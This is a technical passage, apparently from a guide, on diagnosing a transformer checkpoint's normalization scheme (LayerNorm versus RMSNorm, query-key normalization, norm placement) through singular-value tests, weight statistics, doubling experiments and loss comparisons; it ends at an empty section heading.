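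4. Check the d-th singular value. Under RMSNorm it is similar to the values just before it. Under LayerNorm it drops to the level of rounding error.

Some services return log-probabilities, which differ from logits by one constant per prompt. Finlayson and colleagues show that subtracting each vector's mean over the vocabulary gives the same result for both. The investigator should do this before step 2, which averages over prompts rather than the vocabulary.

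Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models and found the drop only in those with LayerNorm. They then used log-probabilities from the public interface to find the drop in OpenAI's ada and babbage, which also use LayerNorm. They couldn't test GPT-3.5 because they had already deleted its data for security reasons.

The researchers knew of no open RMSNorm models with biases, so they tested Gopher-7B, a DeepMind model that has both, to check that biases wouldn't cause a false positive. Its d-th singular value didn't drop, which supports the explanation that mean-centering causes the drop.

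The test always worked in 32-bit precision, but at lower precision it needed two changes. Carlini and colleagues first subtracted a single reference vector, but subtracting the average over all prompts worked better. It also helped to calculate this average in the lower precision and convert to 64-bit only to compute the singular values.

Counting the large singular values of the original logits isn't accurate enough, because the error can be as large as the effect of LayerNorm. Before subtracting anything, Carlini and colleagues estimated a width of 2047 for Pythia-1.4B and 1599 for GPT-2 XL, whose true widths are 2048 and 1600. Both estimates had an uncertainty of 1, and the one for LLaMA 7B had an uncertainty of 2. An investigator with the checkpoint already knows the width d from the embedding matrix and can compare the d-th singular value before and after the subtraction. If the LayerNorm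 has a bias, a clear drop at that value should appear only after the subtraction.

GPT-2 Small is a difficult case because its final vectors hardly vary in about a dozen directions, so the count gave 757 instead of 768. All 768 directions appear in 64-bit precision, but the smallest singular values are far below the others, so one more missing direction is hard to distinguish from them. Khilar (2026) reproduced the low count in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* by confining a toy model's activations to fewer dimensions.

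Noise also makes the drop harder to see. In Khilar's toy model with d = 64, the 64th singular value was about 25,000 times the 65th at the lowest noise level and only 2.6 times at the highest. The count was still correct, but counting is much easier at this width than in a model with 4096 dimensions.

Someone who has both the weights and recorded logits from the original model can identify the final norm from a few dozen complete logit vectors, rather than thousands of prompts. To check which model produced an output, Finlayson and colleagues invert the unembedding matrix, subtract the bias and divide by the gain, which recovers the normalized vector. Its entries should sum to zero under LayerNorm. The inversion requires a vocabulary larger than d, which language models normally have, and sufficiently precise logits.

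### What the writing matrices can show

If the investigator has only the weights, the remaining evidence is in the matrices that write to the stream. Each column of a writing matrix is a vector of length d, and the sublayer's output is a weighted sum of these columns plus any bias. If every column sums to zero and so does the bias, the output has a mean of zero for every token. The statistic s compares the column means with those expected from random weights:

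s = d × (average squared column mean) / (average squared entry)

Independent random entries with a mean of zero give s close to 1. A value near 0 means the columns have almost no component along the uniform vector, and a value far above 1 means they have a large one. PyTorch's linear layers store a writing matrix with d rows, so the mean is over each column. The usual GPT-2 files store the transpose, so there the mean is over each row.

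There is some reason to expect training to produce different values of s under LayerNorm and RMSNorm. In a pre-norm LayerNorm model, adding the same amount to every entry of a column doesn't change the loss, because the next norm removes that constant. The gradient of each column therefore sums to zero, as Guo and colleagues show in their analysis of LayerNorm after a linear layer, so plain gradient descent would leave the column means at their initial values.

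In a LayerNorm model, weight decay shrinks the column means, and no gradient counteracts it. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, each step multiplies the means by 0.99997, so after 100,000 steps they are at about 5% of their initial size. The other components of the columns also shrink, but the gradient can restore them. Weight decay alone would therefore push s towards 0. In an RMSNorm model, the column means affect the loss, so the gradient can restore them too.

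Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, complicates this prediction. It divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size. If one column has the gradient (3, −1, −1, −1), which sums to zero, Adam's first update is proportional to (1, −1, −1, −1), which sums to −2. Adam therefore changes the column means even though the loss doesn't depend on them. Shirodkar describes the more general property that Adam's updates don't respect the symmetries of the loss.

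In a LayerNorm model, s depends on the balance between weight decay and Adam's drift, which varies with the training recipe. A value near 1 is consistent with both LayerNorm and RMSNorm. A value of 0.1 in every writing matrix would suggest LayerNorm with strong weight decay, but the investigator should first compute s for a few models known to use each type. The statistic is less informative for post-norm and output-norm models, where the mean of the residual stream can affect the sublayers' output.

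### Checkpoints that software has already centred

If all column means are zero to within rounding error, training is an unlikely cause. Someone has probably centred the matrices in order to convert a LayerNorm model to RMSNorm. *GLF-Q* (2026), a paper on compressing vision transformers, gives a full recipe for pre-norm models. Adapted to a language model, it has four steps:

1. Fold each LayerNorm's gain and bias into the layer that reads its output.
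2. Subtract the mean of each column from every writing matrix, and the mean of each writing layer's bias from that bias.
3. Subtract the mean from every token embedding and, if the model has them, from every position embedding.
4. Replace each LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that has no gain and the same ε.

The stream then starts with a mean of zero, and every sublayer adds a zero-mean vector. At each depth, the new stream equals the old one minus its mean. LayerNorm and RMSNorm agree on zero-mean vectors, so RMSNorm returns exactly what LayerNorm returned before. A model that also uses its embedding matrix for unembedding needs a separate copy, because centring the shared matrix could change the logits.

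Converting LayerNorm to RMSNorm preserves equivalence only if the embeddings are centred too. Under Guo and colleagues' strict criterion, which allows centring only in linear layers, none of GPT-2's 25 LayerNorms can become an RMSNorm, but all 25 can if the conversion also centres the embedding layer's output. The conversion makes the tested models 2 to 12% faster, which is a practical reason to publish converted checkpoints.

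Other software centres weights for different purposes. *SliceGPT* (2024) describes a compression method that multiplies each output matrix by a mean-subtraction matrix before removing rows and columns. TransformerLens has long centred the writing matrices of LayerNorm models by default when loading them into its HookedTransformer class. A checkpoint saved after either step can have exact zero means even if the original did not.

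If a pre-norm model's embeddings, the matrices that write to the residual stream and their biases all have exactly zero means, LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same result. The investigator can then run the model with either, but the centring doesn't show which one it was trained with. Storing centred weights in bfloat16 makes the column means slightly nonzero, but for d = 4096 they are still about 600 times smaller than those of random weights. Coarser quantization leaves larger errors.

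Guo and colleagues also describe a training method that can produce a misleading checkpoint. The program stores an ordinary weight matrix, subtracts its column means whenever it uses the matrix, and then applies RMSNorm. A checkpoint that contains the uncentred matrix looks like any other, and its builders would correctly say that the model uses RMSNorm. But a standard RMSNorm program would skip the centring step when running the model. Using LayerNorm with the same weights would give the right output.

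### Rotated checkpoints

Some compression methods rotate the residual stream, which can hide the direction that LayerNorm removed. *QuaRot* (2024) explains why a pre-norm RMSNorm model allows this. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating before or after normalization gives the same result once the gains are folded into the weight matrices that follow. Multiplying the matrices that write to the residual stream by the rotation, and those that read from it by the inverse, then leaves the model's output unchanged.

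LayerNorm doesn't allow arbitrary rotations because it always removes the component along **1**. Software therefore has to convert a LayerNorm model to RMSNorm before rotating it. The rotation then moves the missing direction from **1** to another vector, so the column means are no longer zero and s can be close to 1.

A singular value decomposition can still detect the missing direction. The investigator places the writing matrices side by side, together with their biases and the embeddings, so that every column is a vector the model can add to the stream. In a converted and rotated LayerNorm model, all these columns are perpendicular to one common direction, so the smallest of the d singular values is zero apart from rounding. An ordinary RMSNorm model is not expected to leave a direction completely unused. If the software used a different rotation in each block, as *SliceGPT* allows, the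 investigator has to test each block separately.

A rotated checkpoint has to run with RMSNorm, even if the original model used LayerNorm. LayerNorm would remove the component along the all-ones vector in the rotated basis, which now carries information the model uses.

### How much the wrong formula changes

Write z_L for the LayerNorm output and z_R for the RMSNorm output, both before the gain and bias and with ε ignored. Dividing x by its RMS r gives z_R, and substituting μ = r cos θ and σ = r sin θ into the LayerNorm formula gives

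z_R = sin θ · z_L + cos θ · **1**

RMSNorm therefore returns the LayerNorm vector multiplied by sin θ, with cos θ added to every coordinate. For (9, 1, 3, 3), sin θ is 0.6 and cos θ is 0.8. The first coordinate is 0.6 × 1.67 + 0.8 = 1.8 and the second is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 = 0.2, as before.

At GPT-2 XL's average angle of θ = 101.48°, running the model with RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm would multiply the normalized vector by 0.98 and then subtract 0.20 from each coordinate, where a typical coordinate has a size of about 1. The RMS difference between the two outputs is √(2 − 2 sin θ), or 0.20 here, so nearly all of the error comes from the subtracted constant.

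At the average angle of Pythia-6.9B, the scale is 0.9999 and the constant is 0.013. The angle varies across tokens with a standard deviation of 1.58°, so the typical constant for one token is larger, about 0.03. In Llama-3-8B, the typical constant is about 0.0026, which is smaller than the largest error from rounding a number between 1 and 2 to bfloat16.

Even tokens with massive activations don't usually have a large mean relative to their norm. If one entry of a vector is huge and the rest are negligible, its cosine with the uniform vector is 1/√d in absolute value, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, for d = 4096. The mean becomes important only if many coordinates are shifted in the same direction.

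The effect on a sublayer can be larger than these numbers suggest. With the gain folded in, each row of a reading matrix multiplies the added constant by the sum of the row's entries. If the signs of the entries are random, this changes the result by about 20% of its typical size in GPT-2 XL and by about 0.3% in Llama-3-8B. But LayerNorm outputs are perpendicular to **1**, so the sum has no effect in a LayerNorm model, and nothing keeps it small. If many entries in a row have the same sign, replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm can shift the result much more. If θ is similar for all tokens, the shift is too, and it acts like an unwanted bias.

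LayerNorm and RMSNorm are hardest to tell apart when the residual stream is almost perpendicular to the uniform vector for every token, because the two formulas then give nearly the same predictions. A wrong choice usually does little harm in that case. In a model like GPT-2 XL, a wrong choice distorts the input of every sublayer and any token prediction read from the stream, but the difference is large enough to detect.

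## Detecting query-key normalization

A model can combine query-key normalization with any placement of the other normalization layers, so the investigator has to test for it separately. Learned gains in the checkpoint usually reveal it, but some models normalize their queries and keys without storing any tensors for it.

### Why models normalize queries and keys

An attention logit is the score between one token's query q and another token's key k. For a head of width d_h, with φ for the angle between the two vectors, it is

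q · k / √d_h = ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos φ / √d_h

The softmax function then turns each token's logits into attention weights that sum to 1. A longer query spreads the logits apart and concentrates the attention, while a longer key strengthens one token's scores across all queries. *QUEST* (2026) describes how growth in query and key lengths can reinforce each other. If attending to a token reduces the loss, training lengthens its key and the matching queries, and long keys can make the queries grow further. Eventually one token may receive nearly all the attention, and training becomes unstable.

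Normalizing the query and key vectors removes their original lengths from the attention-logit formula. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026), omitting this step caused the only divergence. Sirovatka and colleagues adopted it for Trinity largely because they train with Muon, an optimizer that tends to produce larger attention logits than the more common AdamW. Query-key normalization mainly improves stability rather than loss. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* reports validation losses of 2.90 with it and 2.89 without it for otherwise matched 7-billion-parameter models.

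### The formula and its variants

Let u be the input to attention. In the usual version, each head computes

q̂ = W_Q u / RMS(W_Q u) and k̂ = W_K u / RMS(W_K u)

logit = RoPE(γ_q ⊙ q̂) · RoPE(γ_k ⊙ k̂) / √d_h

with a small ε inside each RMS. RoPE, or rotary position encoding, rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. vLLM's code for Qwen3-Next normalizes first and rotates afterwards, as does Raschka's example implementation. Trinity follows the same order in its local layers, which see only a window of recent tokens. Its global layers normalize queries and keys but don't rotate them.

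In the per-head version, all query heads in a layer usually share one gain vector and all key heads share another (Han, Zhao and colleagues, *QK-Normed MLA*, 2026). Two other designs are rarer. *IMU-1* (2026) replaces the gain vectors with a single learned number, and *QUEST* proposes fixing the length of the keys while leaving the queries unchanged.

| Version | Gains per attention sublayer | What has an RMS of 1 before the gain | Examples |
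|---|---|---|---|
| Per-head | two, each as long as one head | every head's query and key | Qwen3, Gemma 3, Trinity |
| Full-width | two, as long as all query heads or all key heads together | all heads taken together | OLMo 2, OLMo 3 |
| Parameter-free | none | every head's query and key | some Llama 4 models |

### Why the residual stream doesn't reveal it

Query-key normalization changes only the attention weights used to average the value vectors. For the value vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4), weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give an average of (3, 1), and equal weights give (2, 2). The direction changes considerably, but the length only falls from 3.2 to 2.8. The residual stream of a pre-norm model can therefore grow in much the same way with or without query-key normalization.

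Doubling the input to attention doesn't help in a pre-norm model either, because the input norm removes the factor of two before the queries and keys are computed. The investigator has to intervene after that norm.

### Three tests

The first test is to look through the checkpoint's list of tensors. Two vectors as long as one head, with names like `q_norm.weight` and `k_norm.weight`, are very strong evidence of per-head query-key normalization. Length alone is weaker evidence, because other norms can have gains of the same length. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for example, three in four layers use a form of linear attention with an RMSNorm on each head's output, according to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). The remaining layers have a small indexer that selects which tokens to attend to and has its own query and key norms.

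In the second test, the investigator runs the checkpoint in a trusted program, copies the queries and keys after normalization but before RoPE, divides them by their gains and computes the RMS. The RMS should be 1 for every token, apart from the effects of ε and rounding. The investigator should check each head before checking the full width, because vectors that pass in every head also pass the full-width check.

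Copying the vectors after RoPE can produce a false negative. For example, normalization with a gain of (2, 1, 1, 0.5) turns the query (9, 1, 3, 3) into (3.6, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3). If RoPE then rotates the first two coordinates by 90°, the query becomes (−0.2, 3.6, 0.6, 0.3), and dividing by the gain gives an RMS of 1.85 instead of 1. The investigator has to undo the rotation before dividing. Keys from a program's cache often need this step.

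For the third test, the investigator doubles the query matrix and its bias, if it has one. The attention logits double unless the model uses query-key normalization, in which case they stay the same apart from the effect of ε. The same test on the key matrix detects models that normalize only keys. The test only requires editing the weights file, so it works even with a compiled program that exposes only its predictions.

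Some files store the query matrix together with other weights. In Qwen3-Next, the same projection also produces a gate that scales attention's output, so doubling the whole projection would change the predictions even though the attention logits stayed the same. The test should double only the rows that produce queries.

Doubling one head's rows in the query projection distinguishes per-head normalization from full-width normalization. Per-head normalization cancels the change, so the logits stay the same. With full-width normalization and 32 heads whose queries are equal in size, the shared RMS rises by a factor of √(35/32), or 1.046, so the doubled head's logits grow by 91% and the others shrink by about 4%.

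The doubling test fails in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's linear-attention layers, even though they normalize queries and keys, because they apply the SiLU function between the projection and the normalization. As in the MLP test, doubling SiLU's input changes the direction of its output, and normalization can't undo that. Measuring the lengths of the queries and keys still works in these layers.

### How large the logits can get

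Ignoring RoPE for the moment, the logit under per-head normalization is

z = (1/√d_h) Σᵢ γ_q,ᵢ γ_k,ᵢ q̂ᵢ k̂ᵢ

Both q̂ and k̂ have a length of at most √d_h, so the sum of |q̂ᵢ k̂ᵢ| is at most d_h. Replacing every product of gains with the largest one gives the bound in *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026):

|z| ≤ maxᵢ |γ_q,ᵢ γ_k,ᵢ| · √d_h

For a head 128 wide with all gains equal to 1, no logit can exceed √128, or about 11.3. If the largest product of gains is 6, the limit is about 68.

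RoPE loosens the bound because it can multiply one coordinate's query gain by another's key gain. Suppose a rotated pair in a head with d_h = 128 has query gains of 4 and 0.5 and key gains of 0.5 and 4. Both coordinate products are 2, which would give a limit of 22.6 without rotation, but a 90° rotation can multiply 4 by 4 and raise a logit to 181. A safe bound for rotated heads is therefore the largest absolute query gain times the largest absolute key gain times √d_h.

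Full-width normalization allows much larger attention logits. With 32 query heads and 32 key heads, each 128 wide, one head could in principle hold the entire norm of both vectors. With gains of 1, the limit on that head's logits would be 32 × 11.3, or 362.

A single recorded logit above the applicable limit rules out the assumed normalization, but logits that all stay below the limit are only weak evidence for it, since ordinary attention can also produce small logits.

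The bound also explains why a model might need gains above 1. If a head of width 128 gives one token the maximum logit of 11.3 and all others 0, that token gets about 91% of the attention in a text of 8,192 tokens, but only about 38% in a text of 131,072 tokens.

The mean gain is a poor guide to the bound. In four runs from *Shortcut Before Circuit*, 26-million-parameter models with 64-wide heads started with gains of 1, which gave a bound of 8. By the end of training, the mean gain was still between 0.85 and 1.07, but the largest gains had reached 1.6 to 2.2 and the bound, calculated without RoPE, had risen to between 20 and 37.

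### Normalization that leaves no tensor

Llama 4 is the best-known case where query-key normalization is hard to detect. Its code, as updated in llama-stack-mirror's *fix*, applies an RMSNorm without weights to queries and keys after RoPE. Applying it before RoPE would give the same result, because rotation preserves length and the norm has no gain. MaxText's version of the block has the same two width-d norms as earlier Llama models, so the list of norms doesn't reveal the extra step.

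Models in the same family can differ in whether they use query-key normalization. Llama 4 Scout uses it, but the larger Llama 4 Maverick doesn't. In Scout, every fourth layer omits both RoPE and the normalization, so the investigator has to test more than one layer. MaxText also turns the normalization off in the image encoder.

Relying on software defaults is especially risky without the configuration file. `use_qk_norm` is on by default in Hugging Face's Llama 4 configuration and off by default in llama-stack-mirror, so the same weights could run with the normalization in one library and without it in the other, and neither would report a missing tensor.

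The name "L2Norm" can also mislead, because older Llama 4 code used it for a module that divides by the RMS. Dividing by the L2 norm instead would make each query and key √128 times shorter and every logit 128 times smaller, leaving attention almost uniform.

If only the weights are available, an investigator who knows the input norm can compute the first block's raw queries and keys directly from token embeddings. Raw logits in the hundreds for ordinary tokens would suggest that this calculation is missing a normalization, while moderate logits are consistent with a model with or without query-key normalization. Comparing the loss of both versions on ordinary text gives much stronger evidence.

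### Soft-capping, clipping and value normalization

Logit soft-capping also limits attention logits and stores no tensor, but it acts on the logits themselves, as *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) explains. Gemma 2 replaces each logit z with 50 · tanh(z/50), so none can exceed 50. Doubling the query matrix distinguishes the two methods because it would raise a raw logit from 10 to 20 and its capped value from 9.9 to 19.0, but would leave the logit unchanged under query-key normalization.

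Han and colleagues describe QK-Clip as a training method that rescales the query and key weights whenever the largest logit passes a threshold. The finished checkpoint already contains the rescaled weights, so adding a normalization would be a mistake.

Some models also normalize values. Gemma 3n's value norm has no gain, although its query and key norms do. The investigator can test for value normalization by doubling the value matrix and measuring the weighted average of the values before the output projection. An unchanged average indicates value normalization. Measuring after the output projection could mislead, because an output norm would also hide the doubling.

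### Unusually large gains

Because normalization removes the original lengths of the queries and keys, a model can enlarge its logits mainly through the gains. Doubling both the query gain and the key gain quadruples every logit. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* says that Qwen3 used query-key normalization but some of its norm weights became abnormally large. It gives no figures and doesn't name the affected norms. The developers responded by using zero-centred gains and applying weight decay to them.

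*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that growing attention scales led to abrupt rises in loss when a model for tabular data was trained without query-key normalization. With normalization, the gains and a separate query scale kept growing in one layer, but the loss stayed nearly constant and the gradients grew only later. A large gain in a checkpoint may therefore be a real product of training, and the investigator shouldn't alter it.

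Wang and colleagues advise against decaying output gains or query and key gains, but their experiment switched decay for both groups together, so it doesn't show which group's decay caused the harm. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from August 2026, keeps zero-centred RMSNorm throughout, and its developers report that they trained it without QK-Clip and saw no loss spikes. They attribute this stability to several changes, including gates on the residual stream.

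Zero-centred storage matters more in attention than elsewhere because an error affects both the queries and the keys. If the stored gains are 0.5 and the model should apply 1.5, using 0.5 for both makes the logits one-ninth of their correct size.

*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) found that when training used Muon, attention logits kept growing under OLMo 3's full-width normalization, and some heads' query and key matrices became much larger than others. Per-head normalization stopped both. A strong imbalance between heads is therefore no reason to rule out full-width normalization.

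### What happens if the investigator misses it

Suppose two tokens should have logits of 2 and 1, which give attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the gains are 1, the raw query has an RMS of 3, and both raw keys have an RMS of 4, leaving out the normalization multiplies both logits by 12. The first token then gets more than 99.999% of the attention. If the query and keys all have an RMS of 0.3 instead, the logits shrink to 0.18 and 0.09, and the weights are almost equal, at 0.52 and 0.48.

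Omitting query-key normalization produces the wrong attention weights in every attention sublayer that should apply it. The first such sublayer mixes the values in the wrong proportions and adds the result to the residual stream. The MLP then gets the wrong input, and the next block computes its queries, keys and values from wrong inputs and also weights the values incorrectly. Only the activations before the first wrong attention output are reliable.

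Adding query-key normalization to a model trained without it is also harmful, because that model's key lengths carry information. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* tested this in 190-million-parameter models by swapping key lengths between texts while keeping the directions. The loss rose by 0.188 (21% higher perplexity) in the model with ordinary attention, but by only 0.00012 in the model with query-key normalization.

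## Confirming the diagnosis by running the candidates

A model trained with one arrangement of norms usually predicts text badly when run with another. An investigator can therefore implement each design that is still possible, run them all on the same ordinary text, and compare the predictions. This is the strongest evidence about placement available without the original program or its outputs, but it is much weaker evidence about finer choices, such as the size of ε.

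### What the loss shows

The loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Giving all V tokens equal probability results in a loss of ln V, which is 10.8 for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000. A working model has a much lower loss. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.10 for GPT-2 Small and 2.56 for GPT-2 XL on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

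A wrong design won't necessarily give a loss of exactly ln V. The loss will be somewhat lower if the model still favours common tokens, and higher if it assigns high probability to wrong ones. The mean loss can also be misleading. A very small number of samples gave one of Baroni and colleagues' modified GPT-2 XL models a mean loss of 130 on The Pile, a large mixed text collection, although its median was only 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. The investigator should therefore record the median as well as the mean, and check whether the loss falls as the context gets longer, as it does in a working model but not in one that only predicts common tokens.

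This test requires the right tokenizer (the program that turns text into token numbers), because every candidate fails with the wrong one. A checkpoint without a configuration may also lack its tokenizer, but the vocabulary size often points to a family whose tokenizer fits.

### Comparing on the same tokens

All candidates have to process exactly the same tokens, because the choice of text affects the loss much more than a small error in a norm does. GPT-2 Small's loss is 3.10 on OpenWebText and 2.85 on The Pile. In *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, replacing 1.5% of the words with "AAA" raised a 190-million-parameter model's perplexity from 122.8 to 141.1, which is an increase of 0.14 in loss.

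1. Tokenize the text once and save the token numbers. Include the beginning-of-text token if the family uses one. Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024) reports that leaving it out raised Gemma's loss in fine-tuning.
2. Run every candidate in 32-bit precision, with dropout (the random switching-off of units in training) disabled.
3. Save the loss of every token.
4. Subtract one candidate's losses from the other's token by token, and average the differences within each document.
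5. Estimate the uncertainty from how much these averages vary between documents, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent.

Comparing the candidates' losses token by token on the same text makes small differences much easier to detect. Suppose the sample has 200 documents of 500 tokens each, and single-token losses have a standard deviation of 3. If the two candidates ran on different samples of this size, the difference between their average losses would have a standard error of about 0.013, even ignoring the dependence between tokens. If they run on the same sample, and the average difference per document has a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error is 0.02/√200, or about 0.0014. A true difference of 0.006 would be less than half a standard error in the first comparison and about four standard errors in the second.

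Two candidate designs can also be compared by the distribution of changes in the probability of each correct token. llama.cpp's documentation describes this method for judging quantized models. Roughly symmetric changes suggest noise, while clearly larger losses than gains mean that the model has become worse.

A statistically clear difference in loss can still favour the wrong design. If a model is overconfident on the test text, an error that shrinks its logits slightly may lower the loss. The risk is greater with chat models, because their training no longer aims only at predicting ordinary text. Dividing each candidate's logits by a constant fitted to that candidate on separate text removes much of this advantage. A small difference should also hold across text of several kinds and lengths.

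### Changing one choice at a time

It helps to make every choice a separate setting in the same program, so that two runs can differ in only one respect. Modular's *rms_norm*, for example, has separate settings for ε, for a number added to the stored gain (1 for zero-centred storage), and for whether rounding happens before or after multiplying by the gain.

Changing one setting at a time can fail if both the placement and the gain storage convention are wrong, because correcting only one may leave the loss near chance. The investigator should first run all plausible combinations of the settings that can ruin the predictions, then vary the other settings one by one from the best result. Four placements and two storage conventions require eight runs, but the stored gain values usually show which convention applies, which reduces the number to four.

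The table gives the expected effect of each mistake. Most entries are derived from the formulas because few sources report the model's loss with only one mistake present.

| Wrong choice | Expected effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Pre-norm, output-norm or post-norm confused | loud: near chance |
| Stored gains near 0 used without adding 1 | loud: near chance |
| Embedding scale of √d left out | probably loud in a pre-norm model |
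| Query-key normalization left out | usually loud; milder if the raw queries and keys happen to have suitable lengths |
| Parallel block run as sequential, or the reverse | clearly worse, perhaps not near chance |
| LayerNorm and RMSNorm confused | quiet if the stream's mean is close to zero |
| ε wrong by a factor of ten | quiet, and larger on long texts |
| Query gain and key gain swapped | quiet or absent |

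The last error is easy to make when tensor names are missing. Without RoPE, swapping the two gain vectors doesn't change the logit, which depends only on the products of matching gains. Swapping them matters with RoPE only to the extent that the gains differ within a rotated pair.

If every candidate stays near chance, the mistake is probably outside the norms. Bin Adil and Aamir note that conversion to GGUF reorders the rows of the query and key matrices in Llama-type models, so code written for the original order rotates the wrong coordinates together. Hugging Face's *Legacy model contribution*, a guide for developers who port models, recommends printing every stored weight that the new code didn't use, a list that would include any forgotten gain vector.

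Running a candidate on a single token can separate attention errors from other errors. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* recommends starting this way because it exposes most bugs. Unless the model has learned attention sinks, the token's attention weight is 1 whatever the queries and keys are, so RoPE and query-key normalization have no effect. If a candidate predicts sensible second tokens but fails on longer texts, its normalization placement is probably right and its attention code is probably wrong.

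### Evidence on loud errors

No one seems to have published the loss of a pre-norm checkpoint run as output-norm, or the reverse, but the formulas suggest severe damage. In a pre-norm model run as output-norm, the first attention sublayer receives raw embeddings, which may be 50 times smaller than the normalized input it learned to use. The program then rescales the sublayer's output using a gain that the model learned for a different purpose. The next sublayer reads the sum of that output and the embeddings, and the error compounds through the network.

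The closest experimental evidence comes from Baroni and colleagues, who removed LayerNorm from the GPT-2 models. They kept the mean subtraction, gain and bias, but replaced each token's standard deviation with a constant, the average over many tokens. They report that doing this to all the norms at once "irreparably breaks" the model, but they give no loss for it. Their change was milder than a wrong placement in one respect, because the activations of typical tokens still reached each sublayer at about the right size.

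Baroni and colleagues removed one norm at a time and fine-tuned in between. On text filtered to resemble GPT-2's training data, their final models' losses were only about 0.03 to 0.1 above those of the best comparison models. The loss spiked most when they removed the MLP norms, but this may not mean that MLP norms matter more, because they removed those first. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reached similar losses by fading out all the internal norms together during fine-tuning, so removing norms gradually seems to matter more than the order.

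For a fine-tuned checkpoint, the design with the lowest loss is the one that fits the latest weights. It may not be the one used in pretraining, because a model can adapt to a different normalization within a few hundred training steps.

Something like this probably happened with Meta's OPT models. In *Bug fix!*, patrickvonplaten described a "sneaky bug" in the Hugging Face version that forced an update of the checkpoints. The corrected files add the setting `_remove_final_layer_norm`, set to false. According to a comment in vLLM's code, the setting exists only for checkpoints fine-tuned before version 4.20.1 of the Transformers library. The early port therefore appears to have run OPT without its final norm, and the error was mild enough that people fine-tuned the model anyway. Anyone who runs one of those fine-tuned models today has to leave out the final norm. None of these pages gives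 a loss for the faulty version.

### Evidence on quiet errors

Epsilon is the best-measured case. On Wikitext, raising ε from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ increased a Llama model's perplexity from 5.403 to 5.435 with contexts of 4,096 tokens, and from 6.358 to 6.446 with 8,192. These are loss increases of 0.006 and 0.014. The differences were smaller at 2,048 tokens and below, so a test on short passages could easily miss them.

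In 2023 a user who ran Llama 2 in a port with ε fixed at 10⁻⁶ found that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models scored only about as well as the first Llama 7B on a multiple-choice exam. The user blamed ε, but the perplexity changes above make it doubtful that ε alone could lower the scores that much. A configuration file wouldn't necessarily have helped, since in *RMSNorm eps value is wrong*, qnixsynapse traced an incorrect ε in a converted model to an error in the official Hugging Face repository.

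Google's Gemma is the best-known case of several quiet errors in the same model. In March 2024, Unsloth listed problems in different implementations, including these:

- **Embedding scale.** For d = 3072, Gemma's factor of √d is 55.4256. The original code rounds this to 55.5 in bfloat16, a difference of 0.13%.
- **Zero-centred gains.** The program has to compute 1 + w in 32-bit precision, because bfloat16 rounds small values of w away.
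- **Positions.** In one implementation, RoPE positions 8190 and 8191 both became 8192.

*Dont download, google scuttled this model*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, summarizes this work and reports that all the fixes together reduced the numerical error about 100-fold, mainly on long texts. That figure measures a difference between implementations, not a change in loss, and neither page gives the loss caused by each bug. More precise code also isn't always more faithful to the model. If Google trained it with an embedding scale of 55.5, a program that uses 55.4256 is slightly wrong.

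Confusing LayerNorm with RMSNorm can be just as hard to notice. Gupta and colleagues concluded that language models' residual streams are on average perpendicular to the uniform vector, which leaves LayerNorm little mean to subtract. The absolute loss doesn't help identify the formula either, since Kim and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter models with each and saw no notable difference in performance. Only the difference between two runs of the same weights, one with each formula, is informative, and it disappears if someone has already converted the checkpoint by the method of Jiang and colleagues.

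A small change in loss doesn't guarantee that the model's internal values are right. The loss depends only on the final logits and is averaged over many tokens, while an interpretability study may concern a single coordinate or layer. Some coordinates matter far more than others. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha et al., 2021) found that disabling a few unusually large LayerNorm gains and biases in BERT-type models, less than 0.0001% of the weights, significantly worsened the loss and the results on other tasks. The same relative error might therefore change the loss noticeably in one of these coordinates but never show up in it when confined to an ordinary one.

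### Comparing logits with a reference

Recorded outputs from the original model allow a much stricter test. The right candidate should reproduce every logit to within rounding error, so a few passages are enough to rule out most mistakes, including subtle ones.

Rounding error depends on numerical precision. TransformerLens reports that two correct implementations usually differ by less than 0.00005 in 32-bit precision and treats differences of 0.0001 or more as suspicious. In bfloat16, differences of up to 0.01 are normal. Hugging Face's porting guide allows 0.001, so a difference of 0.0005 would be acceptable there but suspicious under the TransformerLens rule. NVIDIA's *Add New Models* compares log-probabilities from training and inference programs on a scale where 1.0 is a perfect match, and says that anything above 1.05 needs investigation.

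If both programs are available, running them in 64-bit precision shows whether a difference between their outputs comes from a bug or from rounding. According to TransformerLens, a difference caused by rounding shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude, while one caused by a bug stays the same size. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a model that seemed to differ considerably from its unfolded version after its normalization replacements were folded into the neighbouring weights. The two versions were algebraically equal but rounded differently in bfloat16, and the later checks used 32-bit precision.

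The choice of similarity measure also matters. Modular's *logit comparison* describes mean absolute error, which averages the absolute differences between individual logits, and cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the two logit vectors. Cosine distance can't detect an error that multiplies all logits by the same positive number. For example, (4, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) have a cosine distance of 0 and the same top token, but that token's probability is 0.87 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. Mean absolute error does detect the difference, with a value of 1.

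If the reference includes intermediate vectors, the first layer where the candidate's vectors differ from them narrows the search. TransformerLens associates errors in the embeddings and first layer with a missing embedding scale, and a residual stream that is off by a constant factor with a missing 1 + w. Errors about as small as ε suggest the program read the wrong setting for ε.

### A worked diagnosis

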